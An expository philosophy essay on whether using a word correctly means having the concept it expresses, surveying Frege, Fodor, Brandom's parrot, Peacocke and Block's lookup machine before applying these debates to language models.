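# Whether a system that uses words correctly has the concepts they express

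## Concepts in one mind and meanings shared by many

A concept is what a thinker uses to think of a thing or a kind of thing. People think of dogs, for example, using the concept DOG. (Philosophers write the names of concepts in capitals and put words in quotation marks.) Thoughts consist of concepts roughly as sentences consist of words, and psychologists use concepts to explain how people sort things, remember them and draw conclusions about them. Little of this is controversial, but philosophers have disagreed for more than a century about what kind of thing a concept is. Their disagreement affects the everyday judgment that someone who uses a word correctly has the concept it expresses.

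A father uses the word "rash" correctly. He says that his daughter has a rash when red spots come up on her chest, but not when she blushes or has drawn on her arm with a felt pen. He concludes that something must have caused the rash and asks a pharmacist for a cream. We would naturally say that he has the concept of a rash, but this could mean either of two things. It could mean that he has acquired something psychological, either an ability or an item in his head, that explains why he says "rash" when he does. It began when he learned the word and will end when he dies. Or it could mean that he has grasped the meaning of "rash", which existed before he was born. The pharmacist grasps the same meaning, and a French doctor expresses it with a different word.

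### Abilities and inner symbols

The British philosopher Peter Geach gave one version of the psychological notion in *Mental Acts* (1957). He held that a concept is a specific mental ability. A person exercises it in acts of judgment, such as judging at a particular moment that these spots are a rash, and expresses it in the intelligent use of words. Geach did not think words were the only expression of concepts, but he thought they were so central that there was no reason to credit animals with concepts in this sense. He also explained judging by analogy with saying something.

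Geach argued against "abstractionists", who held that people form a concept by picking out a feature that recurs in their experience. The theory looks plausible for RED but hopeless for NOT and OR, which do not correspond to any such feature. It also gets the order of learning arithmetic wrong, since children learn to recite the numerals before they count objects with them. Geach thought the theory failed even for RED. If he was right, a person who understands "not" has learned to do something and has no stored sample of "notness". On this view, two people have the same concept when they can do essentially the same things.

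The American philosopher Jerry Fodor (1998), in *Concepts*, took concepts to be mental items and thought it a mistake to define them by what people can do with them. He started from the representational theory of mind, which holds that to believe or want something is to be related in a certain way to a mental representation, an inner state that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. In Fodor's version, these representations are symbols in a "language of thought", physical things in the brain that have meanings as well as causes and effects. When the father believes that his daughter has a rash, a sentence-like symbol containing the word RASH is in his "belief box", which is Fodor's shorthand for the role beliefs play in guiding inference and action. On this view, thinking is a kind of computation in which one symbol causes another in ways that reliably lead from truths to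 truths, and RASH means what it does because of a lawlike causal connection between rashes and the symbol's occurrence in the head.

A concept is distinct from the possession of it, though the two are linked. As Fodor remarked, if concepts were pumpkins, having a concept would be having a pumpkin. People disagree about what a person grasps or has when he has a concept, but on any theory, his having it is a fact about him. Even someone who thinks that the meaning of "rash" belongs to no one in particular can agree that the father's grasp of it began in his childhood and depends on his brain.

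### Frege's argument that ideas cannot be shared

In the 1890s, the German logician Gottlob Frege distinguished ideas from senses. He used "idea" for sensations, mental images and other items in an individual's mental life, which belong to one person in the way that a pain does. The sense of an expression is the way it presents what it refers to. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" refer to the same man, yet a reader may accept that Orwell wrote *1984* and deny that Blair did. Since both names refer to him, their reference cannot explain the difference. Frege explained it by saying that the names have different senses, which anyone who understands the names grasps. Frege officially kept the word "concept" for what a predicate refers to, but later philosophers in his tradition, such as Christopher Peacocke, apply it to senses, and most of the debate about concepts follows their usage.

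This distinction leads to a short argument. Different people can have the same concept; otherwise the father and the pharmacist could not agree or disagree about whether the girl has a rash. But if each of them forms a mental image of a rash, there are two images, one in each mind. So the concept is not the image, or anything else that belongs to one mind. In *Concepts*, Hans-Johann Glock (2009) noted that the argument does not need Frege's more doubtful claim that nobody can compare two people's ideas exactly, since even two images that were exactly alike would not be one shared thing. Frege concluded that senses are abstract, by which he meant that they are objective, like physical objects, but have no location in space and no effect on other things.

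Although Fodor believed in inner symbols, he accepted the first premise and required any theory of concepts to allow that people share them. He wrote that he and Aristotle both had the concept FOOD, and that he and a four-year-old both had HOUSE. His reason was scientific. "Thirsty people seek water" is a psychological generalisation only if many people have the concept WATER. If everyone's concept were different, it would be true of one person at most.

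Fodor also denied that similar concepts could take the place of identical ones. Suppose two people agree that George Washington was the first American president and that he cut down a cherry tree, but only one of them thinks he wore false teeth. Their concepts of Washington might be called similar because most of their beliefs about him are the same. But if those beliefs are exactly the same, the explanation still depends on identity of content. If they are merely similar, the explanation assumes the similarity it was meant to explain. A theorist could treat similarity as basic and leave it unexplained, but Fodor replied that one might as well treat identity as basic.

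### One type of symbol, many tokens

Fodor accepted Frege's premise but blocked the argument by distinguishing types from tokens. If someone writes "rash" twice on a blackboard, the two chalk marks are tokens of one word, which is their type. In the same way, according to Fodor, the father and the pharmacist each have a token of the symbol RASH in their heads, and sharing the concept means that these tokens are of the same type. Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence (2007), in *The Ontology of Concepts*, accordingly charged Frege with a confusion. By his reasoning, they argued, two people could never utter the same sentence, since each makes a separate noise.

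Glock accepted the distinction between types and tokens but denied that it helps. The father has a token in his head that nobody else has, and what he shares with the pharmacist is a type, which is abstract and so is not in anyone's head. Fodor wanted concepts to be shareable and also to be particular things that cause other things, and Glock thought nothing could be both. Two women in different towns may ride "the same bicycle" in the sense that their bicycles are the same model, but there is no single bicycle that they both ride.

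Glock also considered a solution based on the metaphysician David Armstrong's suggestion that a property is wholly present in each thing that has it. If types were like that, one type could be in two heads at once. Glock objected, among other things, that if a property were wholly present in a tomato, a person could destroy the property by painting the tomato.

Glock seems to be right on this narrow point, though the damage to Fodor's theory is limited. Fodor himself described types as abstract. He could have stopped saying that concepts are mental particulars and kept nearly everything else, including the claim that thinking consists of tokens causing other tokens, and Glock allowed for this. Margolis and Laurence count the view that concepts are types of mental representation as psychological, because on that view concepts have tokens in people's heads.

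It is harder to say what makes two tokens belong to one type. Written words can usually be sorted by spelling. Glock took Fodor to sort symbols in the head by how the brain processes them, and objected that people can share a concept without sharing a way of processing symbols. He borrowed an example from Georges Rey. One person thinks of cities with the word "city", another with "ville", and a third with an image of busy boulevards. All three may have the same concept, so that one can believe and another doubt that cities are healthy places to live. Margolis and Laurence answer that the same tokens can be sorted in more than one way. "Cat" and "chat" belong to different types when sorted by shape, but to the same type when sorted by what they are about. In earlier work, which Glock quotes, they compared this to the way that Persians and Siamese are both cats. Glock replied that "city" and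 "ville" are not tokens of any one symbol but share a meaning, and that the concept must then be what the symbols express and not one of the symbols.

This exchange exposes a difficulty for Fodor. He held that content comes from causal connections with things in the world, so ORWELL and BLAIR, which are connected with the same man, have the same content. To tell these two concepts apart within one reader's head, he had to appeal to the symbols, so he counted a concept as a symbol together with its content. But if the form of the symbol helps determine which concept it is, then a thinker with a different inner symbol for cities has a different concept, and whether people share concepts depends on similarities between brains that nobody has checked. If only content counts, people share concepts easily, but ORWELL and BLAIR are the same concept. Frege's senses were supposed to avoid both results.

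### What mental representations explain

Senses also raise problems. The usual word for a thinker's relation to a sense is "grasping", which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), is a metaphor for a relation that still needs an explanation. Senses are abstract objects, which do not cause anything, but thoughts do. Fodor added another objection. A diagram of a triangle can stand for triangles, equilateral triangles, or closed figures in general, depending on how the person reasoning takes it. If a sense is also something outside the mind, nothing seems to prevent people from taking the same sense in several ways, and if they can, senses no longer explain the difference between one way of thinking of a man and another. The philosopher Ernest Sosa suggested to Fodor that this was not a worry, since the only way for a thing to have the property of being red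 is to be red. Fodor was not satisfied, because everyone knows what it is to be red, but "grasping a sense" is a technical phrase that its inventors need to explain.

Margolis and Laurence defend mental representations by pointing to what they can explain, such as how a person is able to have so many different thoughts. If a speaker has on average ten words to choose from at each place in a sentence, there are 10²⁰ possible sentences of twenty words. That is far more than the number of neurons in a brain (about 10¹¹) or the age of the universe in seconds (about 10¹⁷), so no one could have learned these sentences, or the thoughts that go with them, one at a time. A finite stock of symbols with rules for combining them would account for the ability. Theories that treat concepts as bare abilities do little to explain it, because saying that the father is able to think indefinitely many thoughts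 about rashes only describes the fact that needs explaining. Geach's notion may still be correct as an account of what it is to have a concept, but it doesn't explain how anyone is able to have one.

Symbols would also explain how reasons can cause bodily movement. A woman reaches for a glass because she wants wine and believes the glass contains some. If her desire and belief are physical states whose effects fit their meanings, as the effects of a computer's states do, we can understand how they cause her to reach.

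Philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein have long suspected that such explanations explain nothing. Simon Blackburn called them "dog-legged" because they explain the meaning of the word "rash" by an inner symbol with the same meaning, which then has to be explained too. Margolis and Laurence have two replies. The first is that inner symbols may get their meanings in a way that spoken words cannot. Seeing a bird does not generally make people say "that's a bird", but it may well make them think it, so a causal theory of meaning might work for thoughts even though it fails for speech. The second is that the number of possible thoughts is a reason to believe in inner symbols, independent of any need to explain what words mean. Both replies are fair, but the first works only if someone can produce a successful causal theory of content.

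Frege also worried about communication. If understanding a word meant attaching a private idea to it, nobody could be certain that other people attached the same one. Margolis and Laurence reply that communication does not require certainty. It is enough that the father and the pharmacist reliably mean the same thing by "rash" because they learned the word in ways that tend to produce a match. This reply seems right, and it removes one motive for placing meanings outside the mind. The argument about sharing still stands, because it does not depend on what anyone can know.

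An obvious compromise is that concepts could be mental representations sorted by the senses they express. Representations would then play the causal role, while senses would only distinguish one concept from another. Margolis and Laurence call this the Mixed View. They think it is coherent but reject it, because they agree with Fodor that senses fail to distinguish concepts and hope that representations can do this without them.

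The compromise raises the suspicion that the parties are arguing about a word, and that they could settle the matter by calling the symbols "concepts₁" and the senses "concepts₂". Margolis and Laurence answer that one could treat any disagreement this way. In their example, people who judge actions by their consequences and people who judge them by duties could each have their own word for "good", but they would still disagree about what to do. Part of the dispute about concepts is probably verbal, but the choice affects what counts as evidence about the father. If his concept is an inner symbol, his correct use of "rash" is evidence of it, but could have another cause. If the concept is a public meaning, the test is whether his use meets a standard that other speakers also meet, even if what is in their heads differs from what is in his. Geach's abilities fall somewhere between, because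 they belong to one person but other people can watch that person exercise them.

### Concepts and conceptions

The father probably thinks that most rashes come from allergies. A dermatologist can name dozens of causes and recognises rashes that he would miss. If every such difference meant that they had different concepts, they would be talking about different things, and the dermatologist could not correct him. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science therefore distinguishes a concept from the conceptions that go with it. The concept is the representation someone uses to think about rashes. A conception is the information about rashes that the person associates with that concept, which may include facts, images, half-remembered cases and feelings.

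Psychologists came to need the distinction because of their own experiments. They first supposed that a concept was a definition, a set of conditions that all and only the members of a category satisfy. Eleanor Rosch's work in the 1970s suggested that it was instead a prototype, a set of features that members typically have. This would explain why people are slower and less accurate in classifying a penguin as a bird than a more typical bird. Other researchers proposed that people store a few remembered examples, or a small theory of what makes things belong to the category. Each proposal fit some of the evidence. People draw on different information on different occasions, even about the same subject, and no single body of information explains everything they do with a concept. One reaction is to conclude that there are no concepts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science takes a milder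 view, using "concept" for the representation and allowing the information to vary.

A speaker can therefore have the concept of a rash even if their conception of rashes contains many errors, especially if they defer to doctors about what the word covers. So asking people what they know about rashes is a better test of their conceptions than of whether they have the concept.

### The generality constraint

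To have a concept, a person must be able to do some minimum with it. The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed one such minimum in 1982, now known as the generality constraint. *Varieties of the Generality Constraint* (2011) reproduces a formulation on which anyone who can think that *a* is F must also have the conceptual resources to think that *a* is G, for every property G that the person can conceive of. If the father can think that the rash is spreading and that the bruise is painful, he must also be able to think that the rash is painful and that the bruise is spreading. He need not believe either of these things, or ever have a reason to consider them. But if he could not entertain them, it would be wrong to describe his original thoughts as made up of separate concepts, such as RASH and SPREADING, because each thought would be a single unit without parts.

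The constraint excludes some things that look like concepts. English speakers hear a sharp difference between the sounds "r" and "l", so something in them sorts sounds into two categories. But the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science observes that they can hear the difference without having any representation of "r" that they could use in deliberate thought, so what does the sorting need not be a concept. Similarly, a child who says "nappy rash" at the right moments but can do nothing else with the word "rash" is using the phrase correctly without yet having the concept.

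Philosophers disagree about how strict the requirement should be. The father can think that seventeen is prime, but it is far from clear that "the rash is prime" expresses a thought at all. Evans did not require the father to be able to think it, because he limited the constraint to predicates that suit the category of their subject. Elisabeth Camp has since argued against that limit. *The generality of particular thought* rejects Evans's arguments for the strong version and defends a weaker one, which requires a thinker to be able to recombine concepts over some reasonable range.

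Fodor noted that there seem to be no minds that can grasp that Mary loves John but cannot grasp that John loves Mary. He took this to be a fact about the minds that exist, which could have been otherwise, whereas Evans took this kind of connection to be a condition on having such thoughts at all. Fodor's explanation was that the same symbols are used in both thoughts. One can accept Evans's constraint without accepting this explanation, because the constraint concerns which thoughts a person can have, not what makes them possible. A person could also meet it through the abilities Geach describes or through a grasp of Fregean senses.

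### Language models

Computers, too, now use the word "rash" correctly. A language model is an artificial neural network, which Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe as layers of simple connected units with a number, or weight, on each connection. The network processes text in pieces, whole words or parts of words, which engineers call "tokens" in a sense unrelated to the philosophers' one. It turns each piece into a list of numbers and passes the lists through the layers, each of which revises them in light of the surrounding text. It then produces a probability for every piece that might come next. In pretraining, engineers run the network on a huge amount of writing, often trillions of words, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. In posttraining, they train it further on examples of good answers and on people's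 rankings of its responses, until it answers questions instead of merely continuing a text. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring from a model's training that it only predicts text. Further evidence of what it does comes from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. These change with every input, whereas the weights normally stay fixed after training. Researchers can both record and alter activations. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner cite, erasing the information about singular and plural from a model's activations made the model worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

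## A parrot that says "red" and a machine that looks up its answers

Suppose someone trains a parrot to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red, and the bird becomes as accurate as a person. Few people would say that it has the concept RED. The American philosopher Robert Brandom uses this example in *The Centrality of Sellars's Two-Ply Account of Observation* to explain the views of Wilfrid Sellars, an earlier philosopher at Pittsburgh. Brandom grants that the parrot and a human observer both respond reliably to red things and differently to other things. But iron also responds differently to different surroundings, rusting in some and not in others, and nobody thinks it has the concept DAMP.

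On this account, the parrot does not grasp how its response relates to other things it might say. A human observer treats "That's red" as following from "That's scarlet", as implying "That's coloured" and as ruling out "That's green". She need not be able to state these connections, but in practice she can tell what follows from her remark and what would count as a reason for it. A colour-blind trainer could use the parrot to sort socks, as he might use a light meter, but he would draw the conclusions himself.

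When the observer says "That's red", she also commits herself to a claim. Other people may ask her how she knows, and she must take the remark back if it turns out to be false. Sellars illustrated the difference between responding and committing oneself with a story about John, who works in a tie shop. After the shop installs electric lighting, John calls some ties green that turn out to be blue in daylight. Under the lights he still feels inclined to say "It's green", but he learns to say "It looks green" instead. As Brandom reads the story, John uses the new phrase to express the same inclination without making the claim. The parrot is also inclined to say "red", but it makes no claim by saying it, so it has none to withhold.

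If this is right, nobody can have just one concept, because grasping RED is partly a matter of connecting it with COLOURED and GREEN. In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, Brandom compares having a single concept to the sound of one hand clapping. The connections need not be formally logical. Someone who knows what "west" means and learns that Pittsburgh is west of Princeton can conclude that Princeton is east of Pittsburgh, and someone who sees lightning can conclude that thunder will follow. A logician might say that such a person silently relies on a further premise, such as "If there is lightning, there will be thunder". Sellars thought this premise was unnecessary. A child can tell good inferences of this kind from bad ones before she can use the word "if", and Sellars thought that ability was part of understanding "lightning".

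### Roles in a language and roles in a head

The parrot example suggests a general theory that a concept is defined by its inferential role, which is the pattern of reasons for applying it and consequences of applying it. Brandom finds this idea in Frege's first book, published in 1879. Frege held that two statements have the same "conceptual content" if the same conclusions follow from each when it is combined with the same further premises. By this test, a sentence saying that the Greeks beat the Persians at Plataea has the same content as its passive version, which mentions the Persians first, although the two differ in emphasis.

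An inferential role could belong to either side of the dispute between Frege and Fodor. Brandom is concerned with which inferences are correct, and correctness is public, so the father whose daughter has a rash is held to the same standard as the pharmacist. Other philosophers use the term for the inferences a particular thinker is inclined to make, which makes a role a fact about how that thinker's mental states affect one another. The *Semantics, conceptual role* entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) defines this second view, conceptual role semantics, as the view that a representation's meaning is its role in the agent's perception, thought and decision-making. It is a form of functionalism, which defines mental states by what they do within a system.

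The American philosopher Ned Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, recommended the theory for its usefulness in explaining behaviour. When Block says "I am in danger of being run over", he is talking about the same man as when he says "Ned Block is in danger of being run over". But only the first belief is sure to make him jump out of the way, because he might have forgotten who he is. The difference lies in what Block calls narrow meaning, which depends only on what is in the thinker's head, while wide meaning also depends on what the words refer to. If a planet just like ours had its own Michael Jackson, a teenager there and a teenager here could have exactly the same thing going on in their heads while admiring different singers.

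Conceptual roles thus offer a way to tell ORWELL from BLAIR. Fodor had to distinguish them by the form of inner symbols, and Frege by abstract senses. A conceptual role theorist can say that the two concepts refer to the same man but lead their owner to different conclusions, so a reader may infer "It will be political" from "Orwell wrote it" but not from "Blair wrote it". But roles provide only half of meaning, because nothing in the teenager's head determines which singer she admires.

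### Peacocke's account of "and"

A theory of this kind has to say which inferences a thinker must make to have a given concept. The British philosopher Christopher Peacocke tried to do so in *A Study of Concepts* (1992) by giving each concept a "possession condition". Fodor summarised the idea in *Unpacking a dog*, a review in the London Review of Books, as the claim that the conditions for possessing a concept determine which concept it is.

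The simplest example is the concept expressed by "and". Write it as C, so as not to assume in advance what it means. According to Peacocke, C is the concept of conjunction if, in order to have it, a thinker must find three kinds of step compelling:

- from "p C q" to "p";
- from "p C q" to "q";
- from "p" and "q", taken together, to "p C q".

The thinker must find the steps "primitively" compelling, meaning that she does not work them out from anything else. She must also find them compelling because they have these forms. When the father is told that the rash is spreading and that his daughter has a fever, he concludes without further thought that the rash is spreading. He would do the same with sentences about the weather. Peacocke avoided saying that the thinker must believe that C means "and", since only someone who already had the concept could believe that.

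In *Having Concepts* (2004), Fodor argued that the account is still circular because it requires the thinker to accept the steps *because* of their form. Peacocke could not drop this requirement, since someone might make the right steps without understanding them. Fodor imagined a disease, "conjunctivitis", whose victims accept "p and q" exactly when they accept "p" and accept "q", but only as a symptom. If the form in question is logical form, the thinker must see that "John swims and Mary swims" has the form of a conjunction, which requires the concept of conjunction. If it is only the arrangement of the marks, it does not make the inference valid. The inference is valid because of what "and" means, so a thinker who accepts it as valid must already know that meaning.

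Fodor argued that the three rules don't explain what it is to understand "and", because drawing an inference requires first understanding its premises and conclusion. He did not deny that the rules define the word. A definition of "and" can use the word "and", because its readers already have a language to read it in.

A defender of Peacocke can reply that "because" refers to a cause, not to the thinker's reason, so she does not have to notice the form of the inference or judge that it is valid. Her mind is built so that she can join any two thoughts she accepts and derive each of them again from the joined thought. Fodor would call this "conjunctivitis". But if she could do this with every thought she could have, including new ones, and the resulting thoughts guided what she expected and did, it is hard to see what she would be missing.

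Fodor's own theory makes this reply difficult for him to dismiss. He held that an inner symbol means RASH because of its causal connection with rashes, but there are no "ands" in the world for a symbol to be connected with. If anything makes an inner symbol mean "and", it is presumably what the symbol does in reasoning. The charge of circularity seems to succeed against the idea that people come to understand "and" by seeing that certain inferences are valid, and to fail against the idea that understanding it consists in being disposed to make them. (A sceptic may still ask what makes the disposition one to follow this rule and not another that has agreed with it so far.)

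"And" is a favourable case, however. Words such as "tree" refer to things, and for some of them it is natural to add a second kind of possession condition, such as the ability to sort trees from other things. Fodor attacked this too, and his arguments help explain what is wrong with the parrot. If dogs are the only things that bark, a person who has the concept BARKER but not DOG can sort dogs perfectly. A dog that doesn't bark might reveal the difference, but some pairs of concepts have no such test case. Every possible closed figure with three angles has three sides, so no sorting test could show whether someone was picking out figures by their angles or their sides.

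Sorting abilities also don't combine the way concepts do. Fodor's example is an invented species, the night-flying bluebird. Blue things are easiest to recognise in daylight and night-fliers are easiest to recognise at night, so a person could be good at recognising both but very bad at spotting night-flying bluebirds. Yet anyone who has the separate concepts can think about such birds.

Fodor proposed instead that to have the concept DOG is just to be able to think about dogs as dogs. In *Fodor on Concept Possession*, Colin McGinn objects that a person with a splitting headache, or with damage to the parts of the brain used for thinking, might keep a concept without being able to think with it. He holds that having a concept normally makes this ability possible but is not the same thing as the ability. Neither proposal helps much with the parrot. To find out whether it thinks about red things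 as red, we would have to look at what else it does with "red", so its inferences would be evidence even if having the concept did not consist in making them.

### Changing one belief

Suppose that every inference a person makes with a concept helps determine which concept it is. The father used to think that most rashes come from allergies. A dermatologist persuades him that many come from viruses, and he draws different conclusions about his daughter's rash. He would then no longer have the concept he had before. He could not say that he was wrong, because the thought he now rejects is not the one he used to accept. And because RASH is connected with SKIN and VIRUS, and these with many other concepts, the change would spread through everything he thinks.

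Fodor thought this was absurd, because practically everyone has some odd belief about practically everything, so no two people would share a concept. Even the simplest arguments would fail, because accepting the conclusion would change what the premises meant.

Most defenders of inferential roles reply that only some inferences count. Perhaps someone who denies that bachelors are unmarried lacks the concept BACHELOR, while someone who thinks bachelors are untidy is merely mistaken about them. Fodor answered that this depends on a distinction nobody has explained, between truths that hold because of meaning and truths that hold because of how the world is. He saw no reason to think UNMARRIED is part of BACHELOR, and he asked those who call the connection a convention who laid it down and when. Even "copper is a metal", which seems to hold because of meaning, is true partly because of what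 copper is like.

A few philosophers accept that every connection counts. William Rapaport, in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, defends the view that an expression's meaning is its role in the complete system of expressions. On this view, the father and the dermatologist have at best similar concepts, so Fodor's objection to replacing identity with similarity applies again.

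Bringing back reference is more promising. *The Rationalist Reply to Fodor's Analyticity and Circularity Challenge* (2013) notes that inferential roles, narrowly understood, fully account for a concept's content only when combined with an account of what the concept refers to. If the father's word refers to the same condition before and after he changes his mind, he can say that he was wrong about that condition, however much his reasoning has changed. This makes disagreement possible again, but it leaves open how far two people's inferences can differ before they are thinking of the same thing through different concepts, as with ORWELL and BLAIR.

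The missing boundary matters less for the parrot. A theory can be vague about how many inferences a person must master to have the concept RED, just as people are vague about how many hairs a man needs to avoid being bald. Brandom requires only that someone master *some* of a concept's connections with other concepts. The parrot has mastered none, so it fails whichever connections count. The vagueness is a serious fault only in a theory that uses inferences to determine *which* concept someone has.

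### Every conversation on tape

A trainer might try to improve the parrot by teaching it more sentences. It would say "Yes" when asked whether red things are coloured, and "Of course not" when asked whether a red thing could be green all over. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined someone carrying out this kind of training completely, using a machine.

Block wanted to refute a definition of intelligence derived from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Judges can be gullible or prejudiced, so he first improved the definition by removing them. The improved version defines intelligence as the capacity to give a sensible series of replies to any series of remarks. "Intelligence" here means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. Because the definition requires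 only a capacity, people who are paralysed or who choose to play the fool still count as intelligent. Block also granted, for the sake of argument, that one could say what makes a reply sensible without mentioning minds.

He then imagined a large team of programmers who consider every series of sentences that people could type in an hour and keep those that read as a conversation in which at least one party talks sense. They might keep the replies consistent by basing them on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. They record these conversations on tape. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the interrogator replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, picks one and types its fourth. It continues this way until the hour is up.

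The tape would be very long. Block used an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. He supposed, quite arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allowed a hundred sentences for an hour's conversation. Each of the hundred places can be filled in 10¹⁵ ways, which gives

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

possible series for the programmers to sift. Block also described a more economical machine that stores the conversations as a branching tree, with only one reply to each remark. If the interrogator makes fifty of the hundred remarks, only those fifty create new branches, and the number of complete conversations falls to (10¹⁵)⁵⁰, or 10⁷⁵⁰. But there are only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, so each atom would have to store some 10⁶⁷⁰ conversations.

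If the programmers have done their work properly, no question will expose the machine, because they have already prepared a reply to everything the interrogator could type in the time allowed. Asking about this morning's news won't work, because an intelligent person who had been on a desert island would not know it either. The objection that the machine works only for conversations of a fixed length also fails, because the programmers could prepare for a longer one, and human conversations are finite too.

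According to Block, the machine nevertheless has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun and put it on the tape. Block compared the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, taking white against one and black against the other. The man copies each grandmaster's moves on the other board, so they are really playing each other. His games are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he is good at chess. Block added that the machine would be just as stupid if its tape had been produced by a cosmic accident, with no programmers for it to echo, because it would still only be searching a list.

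The machine also shows that the diagnosis of the parrot is ambiguous. The machine will say that scarlet things are red and that red things are not green, and it will give reasons when asked. If mastering inferences means only producing the right sentences, the machine has mastered them. But if a conceptual role is a pattern of causes inside the thinker, the machine has no concept RED, because nothing inside it plays that role. The word "red" occurs on the tape a huge number of times, but no occurrence affects any other. If a programmer's mistake made the machine deny in one conversation that red is a colour, its replies in all the others would stay the same. When a person changes her mind about red, she answers many questions differently, including ones nobody has asked her before. The interconnection that threatened to make concepts impossible to share therefore also distinguishes someone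 who has a concept from a list of correct remarks.

The generality constraint gives the same result. The father can recombine the parts of his thoughts about the rash and the bruise, but the machine can produce the recombined sentences only because someone wrote each one down separately.

### Objections to an impossible machine

Nobody could build such a machine, but Block argued that it still mattered because his opponents were offering a definition. If intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly, then even an imaginary machine with that capacity must be intelligent. A definition of life that counted paper clips as alive would be wrong, and we could say so without having a better one. Block could not say exactly what his machine lacked beyond a certain "richness" of processing, but he thought he did not need to.

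He added that the obstacle is physical, not psychological. If matter were infinitely divisible, the tape might fit inside a human head, and people would still think the way they do now. He also suggested that programmers could make the machine smaller by limiting it to Basic English, which has 850 words, or by having it imitate a bored person who hardly listens to the interrogator. He admitted that these changes only postpone the explosion in the number of conversations.

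Daniel Dennett proposed changing the definition so that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, which would exclude the lookup machine. Block answered that this concedes his main point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the system. He also thought the change risked counting people as unintelligent, because human brains may only put off the explosion for long enough rather than avoid it altogether.

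Block's argument succeeds against the definition but does much less to discredit conversation as evidence. No lookup machine of this kind can exist in our universe, so anything that talks sensibly for hours on subjects the interrogator chooses must be doing something other than looking up complete conversations. That process may still fall short of thought. ELIZA, a program of about two hundred lines that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and turning "you" into "I". Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. But ELIZA rarely fooled people for long if they set out to test it.

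Block's conclusion also rules out only one kind of process and leaves many others open. He did not require intelligent beings to work as humans do. If Martians wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films, he argued, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because they processed sentences in a different order. John Searle had made a broader claim a year earlier, arguing that no program is enough for understanding.

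### Whether language models resemble the parrot or the machine

Millière and Buckner reject a literal comparison between language models and Block's tape, even though the models learn from a large share of what people have written. They cite studies showing that models do store some passages word for word, but also that their capacity to memorise is limited and that they produce text found nowhere in their training data. Arithmetic also supports their view. A network with a trillion weights has 10¹² numbers in which to store what it has learned, far too few to record 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations, so it must reuse the same weights for different subjects.

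A more careful sceptic says that models interpolate, doing well on tasks close to their training examples and badly on tasks further away. Millière and Buckner take this seriously, because small changes in how a task is worded have sometimes made a model's performance collapse. But even an interpolating model would apply what it learned from one case to another, which the lookup machine never does.

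Critics also call language models parrots, but a model trained only on text is in one respect the parrot's opposite. The parrot says "red" when it sees red things but infers nothing from the word, while the model produces sentences from other sentences and has never responded to a red thing. Many current models also take in images. Sellars held that having a concept requires both responding to things and making inferences. Brandom, adapting a phrase of Kant's, calls responses without inferences "blind" and inferences without responses "empty". He allows for concepts that people apply only by inference, but only within a language that also has words for reporting what speakers perceive.

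If conceptual roles are at least half of meaning, however, text may be a good place to learn them. The psychologist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill argued in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022) that models probably capture important aspects of meaning by learning these roles from text. People's writing reflects their inferences. They write that the light was red and so the driver stopped, or that the paint was scarlet and not the green she had ordered. A network can predict such sentences better if it tracks how red is related to stopping, and scarlet to green. Piantadosi and Hill did not conclude that every fluent model has meanings. They took a role to be a relation among internal states, so they held that researchers have to examine how a model's internal states are related, and that its design and training data can't settle whether it has meanings.

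Other writers have drawn opposite conclusions from Brandom's work. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that his theory suits language models because it explains meaning without first assuming that words stand for things. They also see something like a norm in the stage of training in which people rank a model's answers. One of their reasons for rejecting the rival theory, which explains meaning by the conditions under which sentences are true, is that it would imply that models produce language without meaning. They find this counterintuitive, but the argument is weak because a sceptic about models would accept the implication.

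In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) uses Brandom's idea of commitment to reach the opposite conclusion. When a model outputs "the tie is green", people decide whether the statement is correct and answer for the consequences of relying on it, while the model commits itself to nothing. He holds that greater ability would make no difference, because being committed means having a certain position among people who hold one another to account, and no behaviour can show that a system has that position. He leaves open whether future institutions could give a system that position.

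Nobody can sue a model for a false statement, or damage its standing as they could a person's by refusing to trust its future promises. But if commitment is purely a matter of standing, a model's lack of commitment does not show that it fails to grasp what follows from "red". A model can withdraw a claim when someone points out that it conflicts with another. Fenoglio counts this as only behaviour, but the parrot is such a clear case of lacking the concept because it does not behave this way. The parrot lacks both the inferences and the standing, so the example cannot show which of the two is needed for having a concept. Language models draw the inferences but lack the standing, so Brandom's followers have to decide whether reasoning well without standing is enough for having concepts.

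In *Going Whole Hog*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) argue for a positive answer from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands the question when someone asks it for the capital of France. They argue that a system with such abilities also has beliefs, desires and the rest of a mind. They accuse sceptics of two fallacies. The first, which Millière and Buckner also warn against, is to move from "It predicts text" to "It *just* predicts text". Cappelen and Dever compare this to saying that a hundred-dollar bill is just dyed linen and cotton and so has no value. The second is to treat mistakes as proof that there is no mind. Children also give irrelevant answers and make things up, but nobody concludes that they have no thoughts.

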